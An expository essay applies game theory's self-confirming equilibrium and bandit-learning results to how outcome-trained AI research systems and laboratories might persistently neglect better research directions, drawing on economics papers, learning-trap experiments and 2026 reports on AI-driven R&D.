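# Self-Confirming Equilibrium and the Neglect of Research Directions by AI Researchers

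## What a self-confirming equilibrium is and how it applies to choosing research

In game theory, a self-confirming equilibrium occurs when each player does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything its own play lets it observe but may be wrong about what it doesn't observe. A player can hold a false belief about some action for years, because only taking that action would expose the error. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) introduced the concept to describe where players may end up when they learn a game by playing it repeatedly.

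Something similar could happen in research. A laboratory that thinks poorly of a line of work will not fund it, so it gets no results that might change its mind. AI systems now carry out a growing share of AI research, and developers can train them on the measured results of the projects the systems pick. If such a system undervalues a good direction, the evidence against its judgment may never enter its training data. It is unclear how serious this is, because the neglect might last indefinitely or a capable researcher might notice an untried direction and try it. The narrowing people have seen in AI research so far may instead have other causes.

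### The two conditions

In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept in game theory, each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the other players, and those beliefs are correct. In Fudenberg and Levine's self-confirming equilibrium, each player still best-responds to its beliefs, but the beliefs need to be correct only about "on-path" events, which are those that happen under the choices the players actually make. "Off-path" events are those that would happen under choices they do not make.

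A later paper gives the formal version. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, represent a game as a tree of decision points, or nodes. A strategy sᵢ tells player i what to do at each of its own nodes. A belief μᵢ is a probability distribution over what everyone else would do at theirs. In the version with a single belief per player (another version lets many people in the same role hold different beliefs), the conditions are:

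1. sᵢ gives player i the highest expected payoff of any available strategy, when player i calculates that payoff using μᵢ.
2. μᵢ is correct at every node that play reaches with positive probability.

Nash equilibrium requires the second condition to hold at every node in the tree, including those that play never reaches. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore self-confirming, but some self-confirming equilibria are not Nash equilibria.

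The condition is weaker because players who form their beliefs from experience see only what their opponents did, not what they would have done in situations that never arose. Long experience can make those beliefs accurate on the path of play, but it doesn't ensure that they are accurate elsewhere in the game tree.

The 2009 paper illustrates this with a simplified tax model based on work by the economists Alesina and Angeletos. A government chooses high or low redistribution, and a citizen then decides whether to invest. Under high redistribution the citizen does not invest, and the government's payoff is 1.5. Under low redistribution the citizen would invest, and the government would get 2. But the government believes the citizen would not invest under low redistribution either, which would give it only 1. So it chooses high redistribution, observes no investment, as it expected, and keeps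 the policy. Fudenberg and Levine call an objectively false belief like this one a "superstition". They think a government experimenting with slightly lower redistribution would find some evidence of its mistake, but slowly, because output responds with a long lag and many other factors confound the signal.

The idea has forerunners. The economist Frank Hahn described a "conjectural equilibrium" in which firms perceive their current profits accurately but wrongly expect profits to fall if they change their prices. Fudenberg and Levine doubt that real firms get stuck this way, since firms constantly vary their prices in small steps and get plenty of feedback. Pierpaolo Battigalli defined an equivalent concept, also called conjectural equilibrium, for two-player games in which the players already know the odds of every chance event. He showed that in such games a self-confirming equilibrium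 with one belief per player always has the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium. The tax model fits this result because high redistribution is also a Nash outcome, but only if the citizen would respond to low redistribution by refusing to invest, against their own interest.

### One researcher and an unknown payoff

Battigalli's result depends on the players knowing the probabilities of chance events, which a researcher does not know. Game theorists treat chance as an extra player, "nature", which moves according to fixed probabilities. Fudenberg and Levine point out that if players must learn these probabilities from experience, a self-confirming equilibrium can differ from Nash equilibrium even in a two-player game, because players can be wrong about what nature would do off-path.

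A research direction here means a line of work that a researcher or laboratory can fund or leave alone. We can treat it as a single option with an unknown average payoff. Choosing a direction involves only one real player, since the laboratory has no opponent whose strategy it must guess. The laboratory does not know the payoff that nature assigns to each direction, and it learns that payoff only by trying the direction.

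Suppose a laboratory can put each new project into direction A or direction B, and all successes are equally valuable.

| Direction | True success rate | Laboratory's belief | Results the laboratory sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | Every project |
| B | 70% | 40% | None |

The laboratory expects 50% from A and 40% from B, so choosing A is the best response to its beliefs, and the first condition holds. It sees only A's results, and its belief about A is correct, so the second condition holds too. Its belief about B is badly wrong, but it never tries B and so never sees the results that would reveal the error. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, and B is a neglected direction because the laboratory doesn't try it, believing it is worse than A when it is better. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because a laboratory with correct beliefs about both directions would choose B.

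More data from A does not help. After 1,000 projects the laboratory will have seen about 500 successes and will be very confident about A. But under Bayes' rule, evidence shifts a belief about B only if that evidence would be more likely under some values of B than under others. When the two payoffs are independent, a given run of results from A is exactly as likely whether B succeeds 40% of the time or 70%. The laboratory's belief about B after 1,000 projects is therefore the one it started with. (If A and B share some underlying cause, this no longer follows.)

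The laboratory loses 20 successes per 100 projects through this neglect, and it can't see the loss in its own records. Fudenberg and Levine call this an "unknowing" loss, one that a player could discover only by experimenting with other actions. A player could work out a "knowing" loss from what it already sees. Some evidence suggests that unknowing losses matter in practice, at least for people in experimental games. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes a split of some money and the other accepts or rejects it. Fudenberg and Levine report that proposers' unknowing losses were three to five times as large as the knowing losses of responders who turned down ungenerous offers. However, most subjects played only about ten rounds, which is too few to make experimenting worthwhile.

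The opposite mistake is easier to correct. If the laboratory believed that B succeeds 70% of the time when the true rate was 40%, it would switch to B and soon see the disappointing results. This is roughly the situation in the economist Robert Lucas's critique of policy evaluation.

### Bandit problems, greedy learners and exploration

The example is a simple bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. Fudenberg and Levine connected these problems to self-confirming equilibrium in 1993, citing Rothschild's 1974 work as a reason to expect that plausible learning processes could end in a self-confirming equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium.

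A greedy learner always takes the option it currently believes is best and never tries another just to gain information. Even if its starting beliefs are reasonable, bad luck alone can make it abandon the better research direction for good. Suppose the learner knows that direction A succeeds half the time, considers every success rate for direction B from 0 to 100% equally likely, and chooses B in a tie. It will try B first and drop it permanently as soon as failures outnumber successes. If B truly succeeds 70% of the time, the chance that this ever happens is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%, by the standard formula for a random walk. In the other 57% of cases, the learner stays with B forever. Most of the risk of dropping B comes from the first project, which fails 30% of the time.

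The remedy is exploration, which means choosing an option one believes to be inferior in order to learn its payoff. The laboratory needs more exploration the more firmly it holds its belief, and if it were certain about B, no amount of evidence would change its mind. Suppose its 40% estimate for B carries the weight of ten past projects, four of them successful. If it now runs five projects in B and they succeed at the true rate of 70%, the estimate rises on average to 50%, level with A, and a few more projects will usually raise it above A. If the estimate carries the weight of 100 past projects, the laboratory needs about 50 new ones to reach 50%. Based on its initial estimate, the laboratory expects to lose a tenth of a success each time it chooses B over A, so it expects to lose half a success over five projects and five successes over 50.

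Simple bandit algorithms include a rule for exploring. One common rule picks an option at random in a small fixed share of rounds, and another adds a bonus to the estimated payoff of options the learner has rarely tried. Rational learners may also explore without such a rule if they care enough about later payoffs. Fudenberg and Levine write that extremely myopic players do not experiment at all, while more patient players see value in keeping their options open and experiment more.

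### Where training on outcomes comes in

An outcome-trained AI researcher is an AI system that proposes or picks research and whose developers train it on the measured results of the work it picks. Training repeats four steps. The model proposes a project, such as a change to a training method. Software agents or people run it. An evaluation program then scores the result, perhaps by the new method's accuracy on a benchmark. Finally, the training algorithm adjusts the model to make proposals like the high-scoring ones more likely and proposals like the low-scoring ones less likely.

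A system trained this way may have no explicit estimate of direction B's success rate, only a low tendency to propose B. The theory may still apply. Fudenberg and Levine remark that models of reinforcement learning, in which players track only the rewards of their actions, can have very similar properties to models with explicit beliefs. An idea that the model never proposes receives no score, so its probability changes only indirectly, through scores on other ideas. A language model explores somewhat by default, because it samples its proposals at random and will occasionally produce an unlikely one. But as training concentrates probability on what has worked, unlikely proposals can become rarer still, unless the developers take steps to preserve them.

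Running experiments is expensive, so developers may add a research judge, a model trained to predict which research ideas will succeed. They can use it to rank ideas before anyone tests them. If the judge wrongly ranks B near the bottom, nobody tests B, and the judge's next round of training data contains no results from B. Developers can also reward the proposing model with the judge's prediction instead of a measured result, in which case the proposing model learns to avoid B from that prediction alone.

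### Who chooses directions in late 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, says that people still set the company's research goals, choose which ideas and findings to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI also claims to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

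In the same document, OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents using a taxonomy from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that divides AI research and development into six phases. The first, "Decide", covers what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources. OpenAI found that high-level planning remains a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce. This is suggestive, but volume of text is a poor measure of influence, because a short plan can determine how a great deal of computing power is used.

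Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes tracking, among other things, how much AI research and development AI performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic found its model Claude "leads" 26% of this work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. An AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. The next level on the scale requires a system to identify a problem, determine what work it calls for, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. Mint reports that Anthropic has not reached that level in any of the work it measured. So the 26% figure mostly covers AI carrying out work whose general aim a person has set.

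An outside assessment from November reached a similar conclusion. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. In a passage quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR adds that staff attributed the speed-up primarily to AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions, with some signs that autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

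For now, self-confirming neglect of whole research programmes would mostly be a human failing, perhaps influenced by AI advice. Laboratories are still trying to build AI systems that could choose the programmes themselves, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But an agent that works for hours from a short prompt presumably already makes many smaller choices, such as which variants of a method to run or drop, and the A and B example applies to those too.

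### What the application to AI research assumes

Applying the concept to research chosen by AI systems is an inference. Fudenberg and Levine's results are about players in games, and the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic measure how much work AI systems do, not whether a better direction has gone untried. The inference holds only if three conditions are met.

1. **Accurate on-path judgment.** The system has to be right about the directions it does pursue. If it overrates A because its scores are misleading, it has a real problem, but a different one, which better measurement of A could fix. If it underrates A by enough, it will switch to B and discover its mistake.

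2. **Too little exploration.** The system must not try B often enough, or seriously enough, to learn its value. Half-hearted trials may not suffice. In another example from Fudenberg and Levine, two countries grant monopolies to attract a foreign investor. Occasionally one country stops doing so, and the investor moves everything to the other, so the data suggest that a country without monopolies gets nothing. Yet if both stopped, the investor would stay, and welfare in each country would be 4 instead of 3.3. By analogy, a research direction that pays off only at large scale could look worthless in every small pilot.

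3. **No off-path information from elsewhere.** Nobody else can be supplying the missing evidence about B. In the monopoly example, an agency that knew the investor's payoffs could work out that the investor would stay, without ever changing the policy. A researcher with a good enough theory of why methods work might estimate B's value in the same way. More mundanely, a rival laboratory might try B and publish the results.

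## The view that neglect can last indefinitely

On this view, neglect can last because a laboratory tries the research directions it overrates and discovers its mistake, but doesn't try the ones it underrates. Even if a research system starts out making both mistakes equally often, experience should correct only the overrating.

Fudenberg and Levine's 2009 paper is mainly about this asymmetry. They argue that false beliefs that make a good policy look bad can last longer than those that make a bad policy look good, and are "thus potentially worse".

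### Overrated and underrated policies

Their example of an overrated policy comes from the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship economists estimate under one government policy may no longer hold when that policy changes, because people respond to the change.

Fudenberg and Levine illustrate this with a ruler and a peasant. The peasant can eat his seed corn, which is worth 1 to him, or plant it and grow 4 units. The ruler has promised to take only 1 unit in peacetime but takes all 4 in a war, and war is as likely as peace. The peasant expects 1.5 from planting, so he plants, and the ruler collects 2.5 on average. Then an econometrician studies the records, finds that high taxes bring in 4 and low taxes bring in 1, and advises the ruler to always set high taxes. Once the ruler does so, the peasant eats the seed and revenue falls to zero, so the ruler would almost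 certainly notice that the advice was bad.

Lucas had inflation in mind. Some economists had inferred from the data that permanent inflation would keep unemployment permanently low. Governments tried higher inflation, and Fudenberg and Levine note that the argument for it has more or less disappeared since the mid-1970s.

The paper gives an example of an underrated policy, simplified from a model by the economists Sargent, Williams and Zha. A policy maker values low unemployment at 2 and low inflation at 1. Unemployment will be low whatever the policy maker does, so choosing low inflation would give a total of 3. But the policy maker believes that low inflation causes high unemployment, which would give a total of only 1, and so chooses high inflation and gets 2. (The paper prints 1 for this payoff, but the values it assigns add up to 2.) Unemployment stays low, as the policy maker expected,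 and the belief about low inflation goes untested.

Real governments eventually brought inflation down. Sargent, Williams and Zha argue that a self-confirming equilibrium cannot adequately explain the rise in American inflation in the 1970s or its fall in the 1980s. They prefer a model in which policy makers start with a mistaken belief and correct it as data accumulate. So one of the best-known candidates for a real self-confirming equilibrium seems not to have been permanent.

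### A model with one known option and one new one

We can't tell from the asymmetry alone how much a learner loses or how long the learner takes to recover. Fudenberg and Levine study this with a small bandit problem. A decision maker has used one option long enough to know that its average payoff is 0. Someone then proposes a new option, which pays +1 when it succeeds and −1 when it fails. If the new option succeeds with probability p, its true mean payoff is 2p − 1, so a 60% success rate gives a mean payoff of 0.2, and a 50% success rate makes it as good as the known option.

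The learner's belief about p is a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The learner behaves as if it had already seen α successes and β failures. Its estimate of the mean payoff is (α − β)/(α + β). With α = 2 and β = 3, the estimate is −0.2, and one success would raise it to 0.

Unlike a greedy learner, this learner considers that a trial might reveal something useful for later, and it weights later payoffs by a discount factor, δ. A discount factor of 0.9 means that a payoff next period counts for 90% of the same payoff now, which Fudenberg and Levine regard as roughly right for annual decisions. The learner learns nothing from the known option, so once it returns to that option, it has no reason to leave again. The best policy is therefore to try the new option until the results become bad enough, and then to stop for good. The learner stops as soon as β exceeds α by 1 if δ = 0.5,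 or by 2 if δ = 0.9.

"Learning effectiveness", λ, is the share of time the learner spends on the option that is really better, with later periods counting for less. Let T be the number of periods before the learner stops using the new option. Then:

- if the new option is better, λ = 1 − E[δᵀ];
- if the new option is worse, λ = E[δᵀ].

In both cases, the learner's average loss compared with knowing the truth is (1 − λ) times the size of the true mean. When the effectiveness λ is 1, there is no loss, and when it is 0, the learner always uses the wrong option.

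Fudenberg and Levine ran 10,000 simulated trials for each set of values. In the table below, "underrated" means that the true mean is positive and the learner's estimate is negative. "Overrated" means that the true mean is negative and the estimate is positive, as in the Lucas case.

| Size of true mean | Size of initial estimate | Discount factor | Effectiveness if underrated | Effectiveness if overrated |
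|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.506 | 0.392 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.061 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.000 | 0.475 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.965 | 0.706 |

The fourth row is the most worrying for research. The new option succeeds 75% of the time, against the equivalent of 50% for the known one, and the learner is fairly patient. Yet the learner never tries the new option, and its effectiveness is exactly zero. Its pessimism rests on little evidence, since α = 1 and β = 3 amount to four past projects, one of which succeeded.

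The learner avoids the option because its low estimate of the option also lowers its estimate of what a trial would achieve. Starting from one success and three failures, it needs three successes in a row to raise its estimate above the known option. It puts the chance of that at 1/4 × 2/5 × 1/2, or 5%, while the true chance is 0.75³, or 42%. (This arithmetic is not in the paper.) So a learner can correctly calculate whether experimenting is worthwhile given its beliefs and still decline, because the calculation uses the same mistaken belief that experimenting would correct.

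If someone forced this learner to run a single project with the new option, it would stay with that option forever about half the time. The project has a 75% chance of succeeding. A success makes the learner willing to continue, and the learner then has a two-thirds chance of never giving up.

Fudenberg and Levine describe learning about an underrated option as "all or nothing". If the discount factor is below some threshold, the learner never tries the option. Above the threshold, the learner does try it, and because the option is really better, each further trial tends to encourage more. The learner either finds out quickly that the option is good or has bad luck early and gives up.

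Learning about an overrated option is "gradual and sure". In the second row of the table, a learner that overrates the new option drops it only after three more failures than successes. This takes 15 projects on average, all with the worse option, but the learner always drops it eventually.

In the second and fifth rows of the table, the learner does better when it underrates the new option than when it overrates it by the same amount, so underrating is not always the worse mistake. Fudenberg and Levine say that overrating can hurt a patient learner more, and greater patience is one of the main reasons for thinking that capable researchers would correct their own neglect. The case for lasting neglect rests on the rows with zeros, in which the learner is too impatient or too pessimistic to start.

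### Does the argument assume a wrong starting belief?

In all of these simulations, the learner starts with a mistaken belief. A critic could reasonably ask why a well-trained research system would have one. If its initial estimates were accurate, or at least not biased against new directions, the problem might not arise.

But bad luck can produce the mistaken belief, even in a learner that is not greedy. The learner in the second row, where α = 2, β = 3 and δ = 0.9, tries the new option but gives up for good as soon as its failures outnumber its successes. Fudenberg and Levine do not report how often that happens, but the random-walk formula gives the chance as q/p, where p is the option's true success rate (above one half) and q = 1 − p.

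| True success rate of the new option | Chance of giving it up for ever |
|---|---|
| 60% | 67% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 95% | 5% |

When the better option succeeds 60% of the time, two thirds of learners eventually abandon it and return to the worse one. Effectiveness in that row is still 0.506, because many of them use the better option for a while first and the early periods carry the most weight. Only about one learner in twenty abandons an option that succeeds 95% of the time. Bad luck of this kind therefore mostly leads a laboratory to give up on directions that are moderately better than its current one.

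That learner started out somewhat pessimistic, but one that starts with no opinion can also drop the better direction permanently. One such learner runs a single project in direction A, where projects succeed 50% of the time, and another in direction B, where they succeed 70% of the time. It then always picks the direction with the higher success rate so far. There is a 15% chance (0.3 × 0.5) that B's first project fails and A's succeeds. The learner then never returns to B, because B's rate stays at zero while A's, with at least one success, stays above zero. The total chance of permanently dropping B is higher than 15%, because it can happen in other ways. For example, both first projects might fail and A might then be the first to succeed, which adds about 6 percentage points if the learner breaks ties at random.

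Giving the learner perfectly calibrated beliefs does not help much. Suppose many laboratories behave like the greedy learner that tries B first, and they correctly consider every success rate for a new direction equally likely. Half of the new directions are then better than the established one, which succeeds half the time. Averaging q/p over that half gives 2 ln 2 − 1, so the laboratories permanently abandon about 39% of the better directions. They also abandon every worse direction, as they should, so their only lasting errors are errors of neglect.

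Jerker Denrell, who studies organisational learning, proves a more general result of this kind in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. The paper shows that most Bayesian learners end up underestimating the expected value of an alternative. Learners who overestimate it keep sampling and discover their error, while those who underestimate it sample less and tend to stay wrong.

A more sophisticated learner can still get stuck. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) considered a shop that doesn't know how demand depends on its price and learns only from sales at the price it charges. The shop experiments optimally, given how it discounts the future, but there is still a positive probability that it settles on the wrong price for ever. It stops testing when the expected gain from another test is smaller than the expected cost, and if it has been unlucky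 up to then, its price may still be wrong.

Fudenberg and Levine's doubts that real firms get stuck on a price apply here too, since frequent small price changes should move a shop towards at least a local maximum. Small changes are probably less helpful in choosing research directions. A laboratory can raise a learning rate by 5% and see what happens, but it often can't move 5% of the way towards an unfamiliar approach. Reaching a local maximum also does little to correct neglect if the neglected direction is far from it.

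Laboratories also choose among many directions, which makes it more likely that they have underrated at least one. If a laboratory has ten untried directions, and each independently has a 10% chance of being better than the current one despite a lower rating, there is about a 65% chance that the laboratory is neglecting at least one better direction.

### The hot stove effect

Organisational researchers reached a similar conclusion. Denrell and March (2001) show in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that learning itself can lead people and organisations to avoid risk and resist change, behaviour usually explained by personality or culture. Any process that repeats successful actions and drops unsuccessful ones will be biased against alternatives that at first look worse than they are. They call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove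 lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either.

The bias is strongest against risky and novel alternatives. Suppose direction A reliably produces 0.8 units of value per project, while direction B has a 10% chance of producing 10 units and otherwise produces nothing. B is better on average, at 1 unit per project, but a laboratory that tries it for five projects has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing no value. If B produced exactly 1 unit every time, a single project would reveal its advantage. Novelty matters because a learner has few earlier results with a new option, so each bad result lowers its estimate of that option more.

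An AI researcher trained on outcomes seems to fit this description well, because a few bad early scores in direction B would make it less likely to propose B again. This is an inference from how such training works, and Denrell and March were writing about people, firms and competitive selection.

A language model would usually propose B less often rather than stop altogether. Denrell shows that a learner who samples a seemingly inferior option less, without avoiding it entirely, still tends to underestimate it. However, if the model kept proposing B at some fixed minimum rate, and somebody kept running those proposals, enough evidence would eventually accumulate to correct the underestimate. In that case, the argument supports long neglect more than permanent neglect. Neglect would be permanent only if the rate kept falling or the few proposals that did appear went untested.

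Denrell and March also found that the effect weakens when learners adapt more slowly, adapt less precisely or remember past results less reliably. Such learners try risky and new options more often. For an AI system, this might correspond to smaller training updates after each result or more randomness in its proposals. These conditions help protect good directions from being abandoned early, but they also make the learner slower to give up on bad ones. A developer who tunes training to improve measured results quickly would probably remove some of this protection without meaning to.

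### Learning traps in people

Psychologists have tested whether people get stuck in this way when they have plenty of opportunities to learn. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, use the term "learning trap" for a stable false belief that survives extensive experience. They ran a series of experiments in which participants meet cartoon bees and decide whether to approach each one. Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021), in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, describe the design and repeat its main condition:

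- Approaching a friendly bee earns 1 point, approaching a dangerous bee costs 3 points, and avoiding a bee has no effect on the score.
- The bees vary in four features with two values each, such as two or six legs and a spotted or striped body, which makes 16 different bees.
- Only two of the features matter. A bee is dangerous if it has one particular combination of them, for example six legs and a spotted body. Four of the 16 bees are dangerous.
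- In one condition, participants learn what a bee was only if they approach it. In the other, they find out either way.

In the 2018 experiment, fewer than 25% of participants learned the correct rule when they received feedback only on the bees they approached. Most settled on a simpler rule, such as avoiding every bee with six legs. When participants received feedback on every bee, most learned the correct rule.

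The simpler rule, avoiding all six-legged bees, is very close to a self-confirming equilibrium. Someone who follows it never meets a dangerous bee and never loses a point, so every result matches their expectations. But they also avoid four friendly bees, so they earn 8 points per round of 16 when they could earn 12, and nothing in their experience shows them this.

This trap comes from generalising wrongly, not from bad luck, because a given bee always has the same payoff. People who lose points to a six-legged, spotted bee blame the legs and stop attending to the spots. They then avoid six-legged bees without spots, which would show them that the legs alone are harmless. A research group could make the same mistake if it saw a method fail in one setting, blamed the whole family of methods, and stopped testing that family.

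Computer simulations in an earlier paper, *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015), help to isolate the cause. They used a standard model of how people learn categories, which gradually shifts attention to whichever features seem useful. Simulated learners developed a lasting bias when they received feedback only on the bees they approached. Others received the same amount of feedback on bees the experimenters picked at random, and developed no bias. The bias therefore arose because the learners' own choices had removed the informative cases from the data, not because they had too little data.

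Later experiments suggest that the order of early experience has a large effect. Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, used a version with three features and roughly 75 people per condition. They measured how many participants were following a one-feature rule in a final test:

| Feedback during learning | Order of the early bees | Share following a one-feature rule |
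|---|---|---|
| On every bee | Random | 5.3% |
| Only on approached bees | Random | 21.3% |
| Only on approached bees | Arranged so that one feature seems to explain the danger | 42.7% |

All participants started with 50 points. Among those who got feedback only when they approached a bee, people who mostly used a one-feature rule finished with about 98 points on average, compared with 123 for those who mostly used the correct rule. Liu and colleagues also tried to prevent the trap by showing every type of safe bee before any dangerous one, but 28.9% of participants still used a one-feature rule, which is no improvement on a random order.

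These experiments support the claim that neglect can persist despite a lot of experience, but the size of the effect varies considerably. With a random order, almost half of Liu and colleagues' participants found the correct rule despite the limited feedback. In Rich and Gureckis's 2015 experiment with 101 participants, people with limited feedback chose correctly on 71.5% of test trials, compared with 81.5% for people with full feedback, but the limited-feedback group did not earn significantly fewer points. Rich and Gureckis also note that the original hot stove effect, in which chance results put people off a single option, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory.

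How often people fall into the trap also depends on the rewards. Li and colleagues tested 215 adults and included a condition in which most bees lost participants 1 point and a few earned them 3. Participants in that condition fell into the trap much less often. In the final test, their odds of using the correct rule rather than a one-feature rule were about eight times as high as when most bees earned points. The researchers think that frequent small losses make people attend more closely and explore more combinations. This could be mildly good news for research, where most experiments fail, though AI systems may not respond to losses as people do.

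Greater general ability doesn't seem to protect people from this kind of error. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports three studies of a similar task, in which preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the true structure better. The adults tried to collect rewards and avoid losses, a habit that would usually serve them well but here led them to the wrong conclusion.

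An example of the right behaviour is not always enough either. In *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025) let trapped learners watch a partner who was using the best rule. This helped a significant number of them, but across five experiments the majority stayed trapped.

### How large the unseen losses can be

Lasting neglect would matter little if the neglected options were only slightly better. Experimental games provide some of the few measurements of how much better they are, because the experimenter knows how every player behaves and can work out what each one could have earned. In the ultimatum game, proposers unknowingly lost several times as much as responders knowingly gave up. None of the proposers' losses counted as knowing, because they may have believed that the other player would reject any larger demand.

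Fudenberg and Levine report an even larger gap for the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop or continue. Each decision to continue doubles the total amount of money, but if the other player then stops, the one who continued ends up with less than by stopping. Some players knowingly lose money by giving it away at the end of the game, apparently out of generosity. Others unknowingly lose money by stopping too early, because they underestimate how often their opponents would continue. The unknowing losses are seven times as large as the knowing ones.

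Economists have extensively studied the generosity and spite that players show in these games. Fudenberg and Levine think economists have paid too little attention to players' ignorance of actions they haven't tried, which costs the players around five times as much as generosity and spite do.

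## The view that a capable researcher will correct its own neglect

People who expect neglect to be temporary rely on some mix of four arguments. A capable researcher can see that later gains might make up for a trial's initial loss, or it can work out what a trial would show without running it. It can also notice that an old result is out of date, or run so many small trials that few directions stay untested. Fudenberg and Levine, who described self-confirming equilibrium, also developed much of the theory behind this view and found conditions under which it fails.

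### Patience and the value of a trial

A trial gives the laboratory a result and also the option to continue if the trial goes well or return to its old direction if it goes badly. This option can make a trial worthwhile even when the laboratory expects the trial itself to do worse than the old direction.

The laboratory knows that direction A succeeds 50% of the time and estimates 40% for direction B. Suppose the 40% averages a one-in-four chance that B's success rate is 70% and a three-in-four chance that it is 30%. A one-year pilot in B would reveal which rate is true. The laboratory expects to lose 0.1 successes per project during the pilot. After that, it has a one-in-four chance of gaining 0.2 successes per project every year, and otherwise it returns to A and loses nothing more.

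With a discount factor of δ, all the later years together count for δ/(1 − δ) times as much as the pilot year. The expected gain is therefore 0.05 × δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.5 this is 0.05, which is less than the cost of 0.1. At δ = 0.9 it is 0.45, more than four times the cost. More patient laboratories will test directions they think less likely to work:

| Discount factor | Smallest chance of B being the better direction that justifies the pilot |
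|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 3 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 101 |

The Gittins index combines an option's estimated payoff and the value of learning about it in a single number. It is the guaranteed payoff per period at which a learner is indifferent between taking the guarantee immediately and trying the option first, with the freedom to switch to the guarantee later. The statistician John Gittins proved that if the options are independent and their payoffs don't drift, a learner does best by always choosing the option with the highest index. In the example, B's index is 0.46 at δ = 0.5 and 0.61 at δ = 0.9. A's index is 0.50 in both cases, because the laboratory has nothing left to learn about it. The more patient laboratory (δ = 0.9) therefore chooses B while still believing that A is probably better.

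Patience also protects a learner from bad luck. Fudenberg and Levine took the stopping rules for their simulations from Gittins's tables, and a more patient learner tolerates more failures before it stops. If B succeeds 60% of the time, a learner that gives up once failures lead successes by one has a 67% chance of abandoning B for ever, as noted in the previous section. The chance falls to 13% if the learner waits until failures lead by five, and to under 2% if it waits until they lead by ten.

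A general theorem supports this view. *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) models a large population that plays the same game repeatedly with randomly chosen partners. Players see what happens in their own matches and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Their lives are finite, so some players are always young and still learning. If lives are long, players are very patient, and their starting beliefs don't rule out any possibility, the population's behaviour approximates a Nash equilibrium. For one laboratory facing nature, that means choosing the best direction. The original proof assumed that players know the probabilities of chance events, but Levine and Fudenberg later noted that the result also holds when players have to learn them.

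The theorem describes what happens as patience approaches its maximum, and real laboratories may be much less patient than that. In the previous section's simulations, a learner with a discount factor of 0.9 never tried an option that succeeded 75% of the time. Research directions also go out of date. If there is a 30% chance each year that the field moves on and B loses its value, the effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.63, which is below the minimum of 0.67 that the laboratory in the example needs to run the pilot.

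An AI researcher trained on outcomes could be very capable and still behave like an impatient learner. If developers score each proposal only on its own result, a proposal that mainly produces information for later projects gets no credit for that information. This is an inference from the training method. Developers could avoid the problem by rewarding the system for results over a long series of projects.

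### False beliefs that survive patience

Even extremely patient learners can keep some false beliefs. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) uses two superstitions about crime to explain why.

Suppose people grow up believing that lightning strikes anyone who commits a crime, when in fact it strikes criminals and everyone else at the same rate. Patient young people will commit a few crimes to see what happens, find that doing so doesn't make them more likely to be struck, and give up the belief. The laboratory's mistake about direction B is similar, because a single actor can expose it by trying a single action.

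The Code of Hammurabi seems to have relied on a more durable belief, that guilty people are more likely to drown than innocent ones. Under its second law, an accused person had to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house. If he survived, he took the accuser's house and the accuser was put to death.

In Fudenberg and Levine's simplified game, a suspect first decides whether to commit a crime. If he does, a witness either accuses him truthfully or falsely accuses someone else. Suppose that:

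- the river drowns half of all accused people, guilty or innocent;
- punishment costs 10, whether the suspect or the witness suffers it;
- a crime is worth 2 to the criminal;
- a false accusation is worth 2 to the witness.

A truthful witness can expect a payoff of −5, because half the time the accused survives and the witness is punished. Lying would actually give the witness −3 on average, but he believes that an innocent person never drowns, so he expects −8 from lying and tells the truth. The suspect can then expect −3 from committing a crime, so he doesn't commit one.

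Young suspects test their beliefs by committing crimes, and they correctly learn that crime leaves them worse off. Witnesses have much less reason to test theirs. They act only after a crime, and crimes are rare, so a witness who discovered that lying was safe might wait a very long time to use the discovery. The same reasoning applies to the pilot in direction B. If the laboratory could use B in only a fraction r of later years, its expected gain at δ = 0.9 would be 0.45r, and the pilot would be worthwhile only if r were above about 22%.

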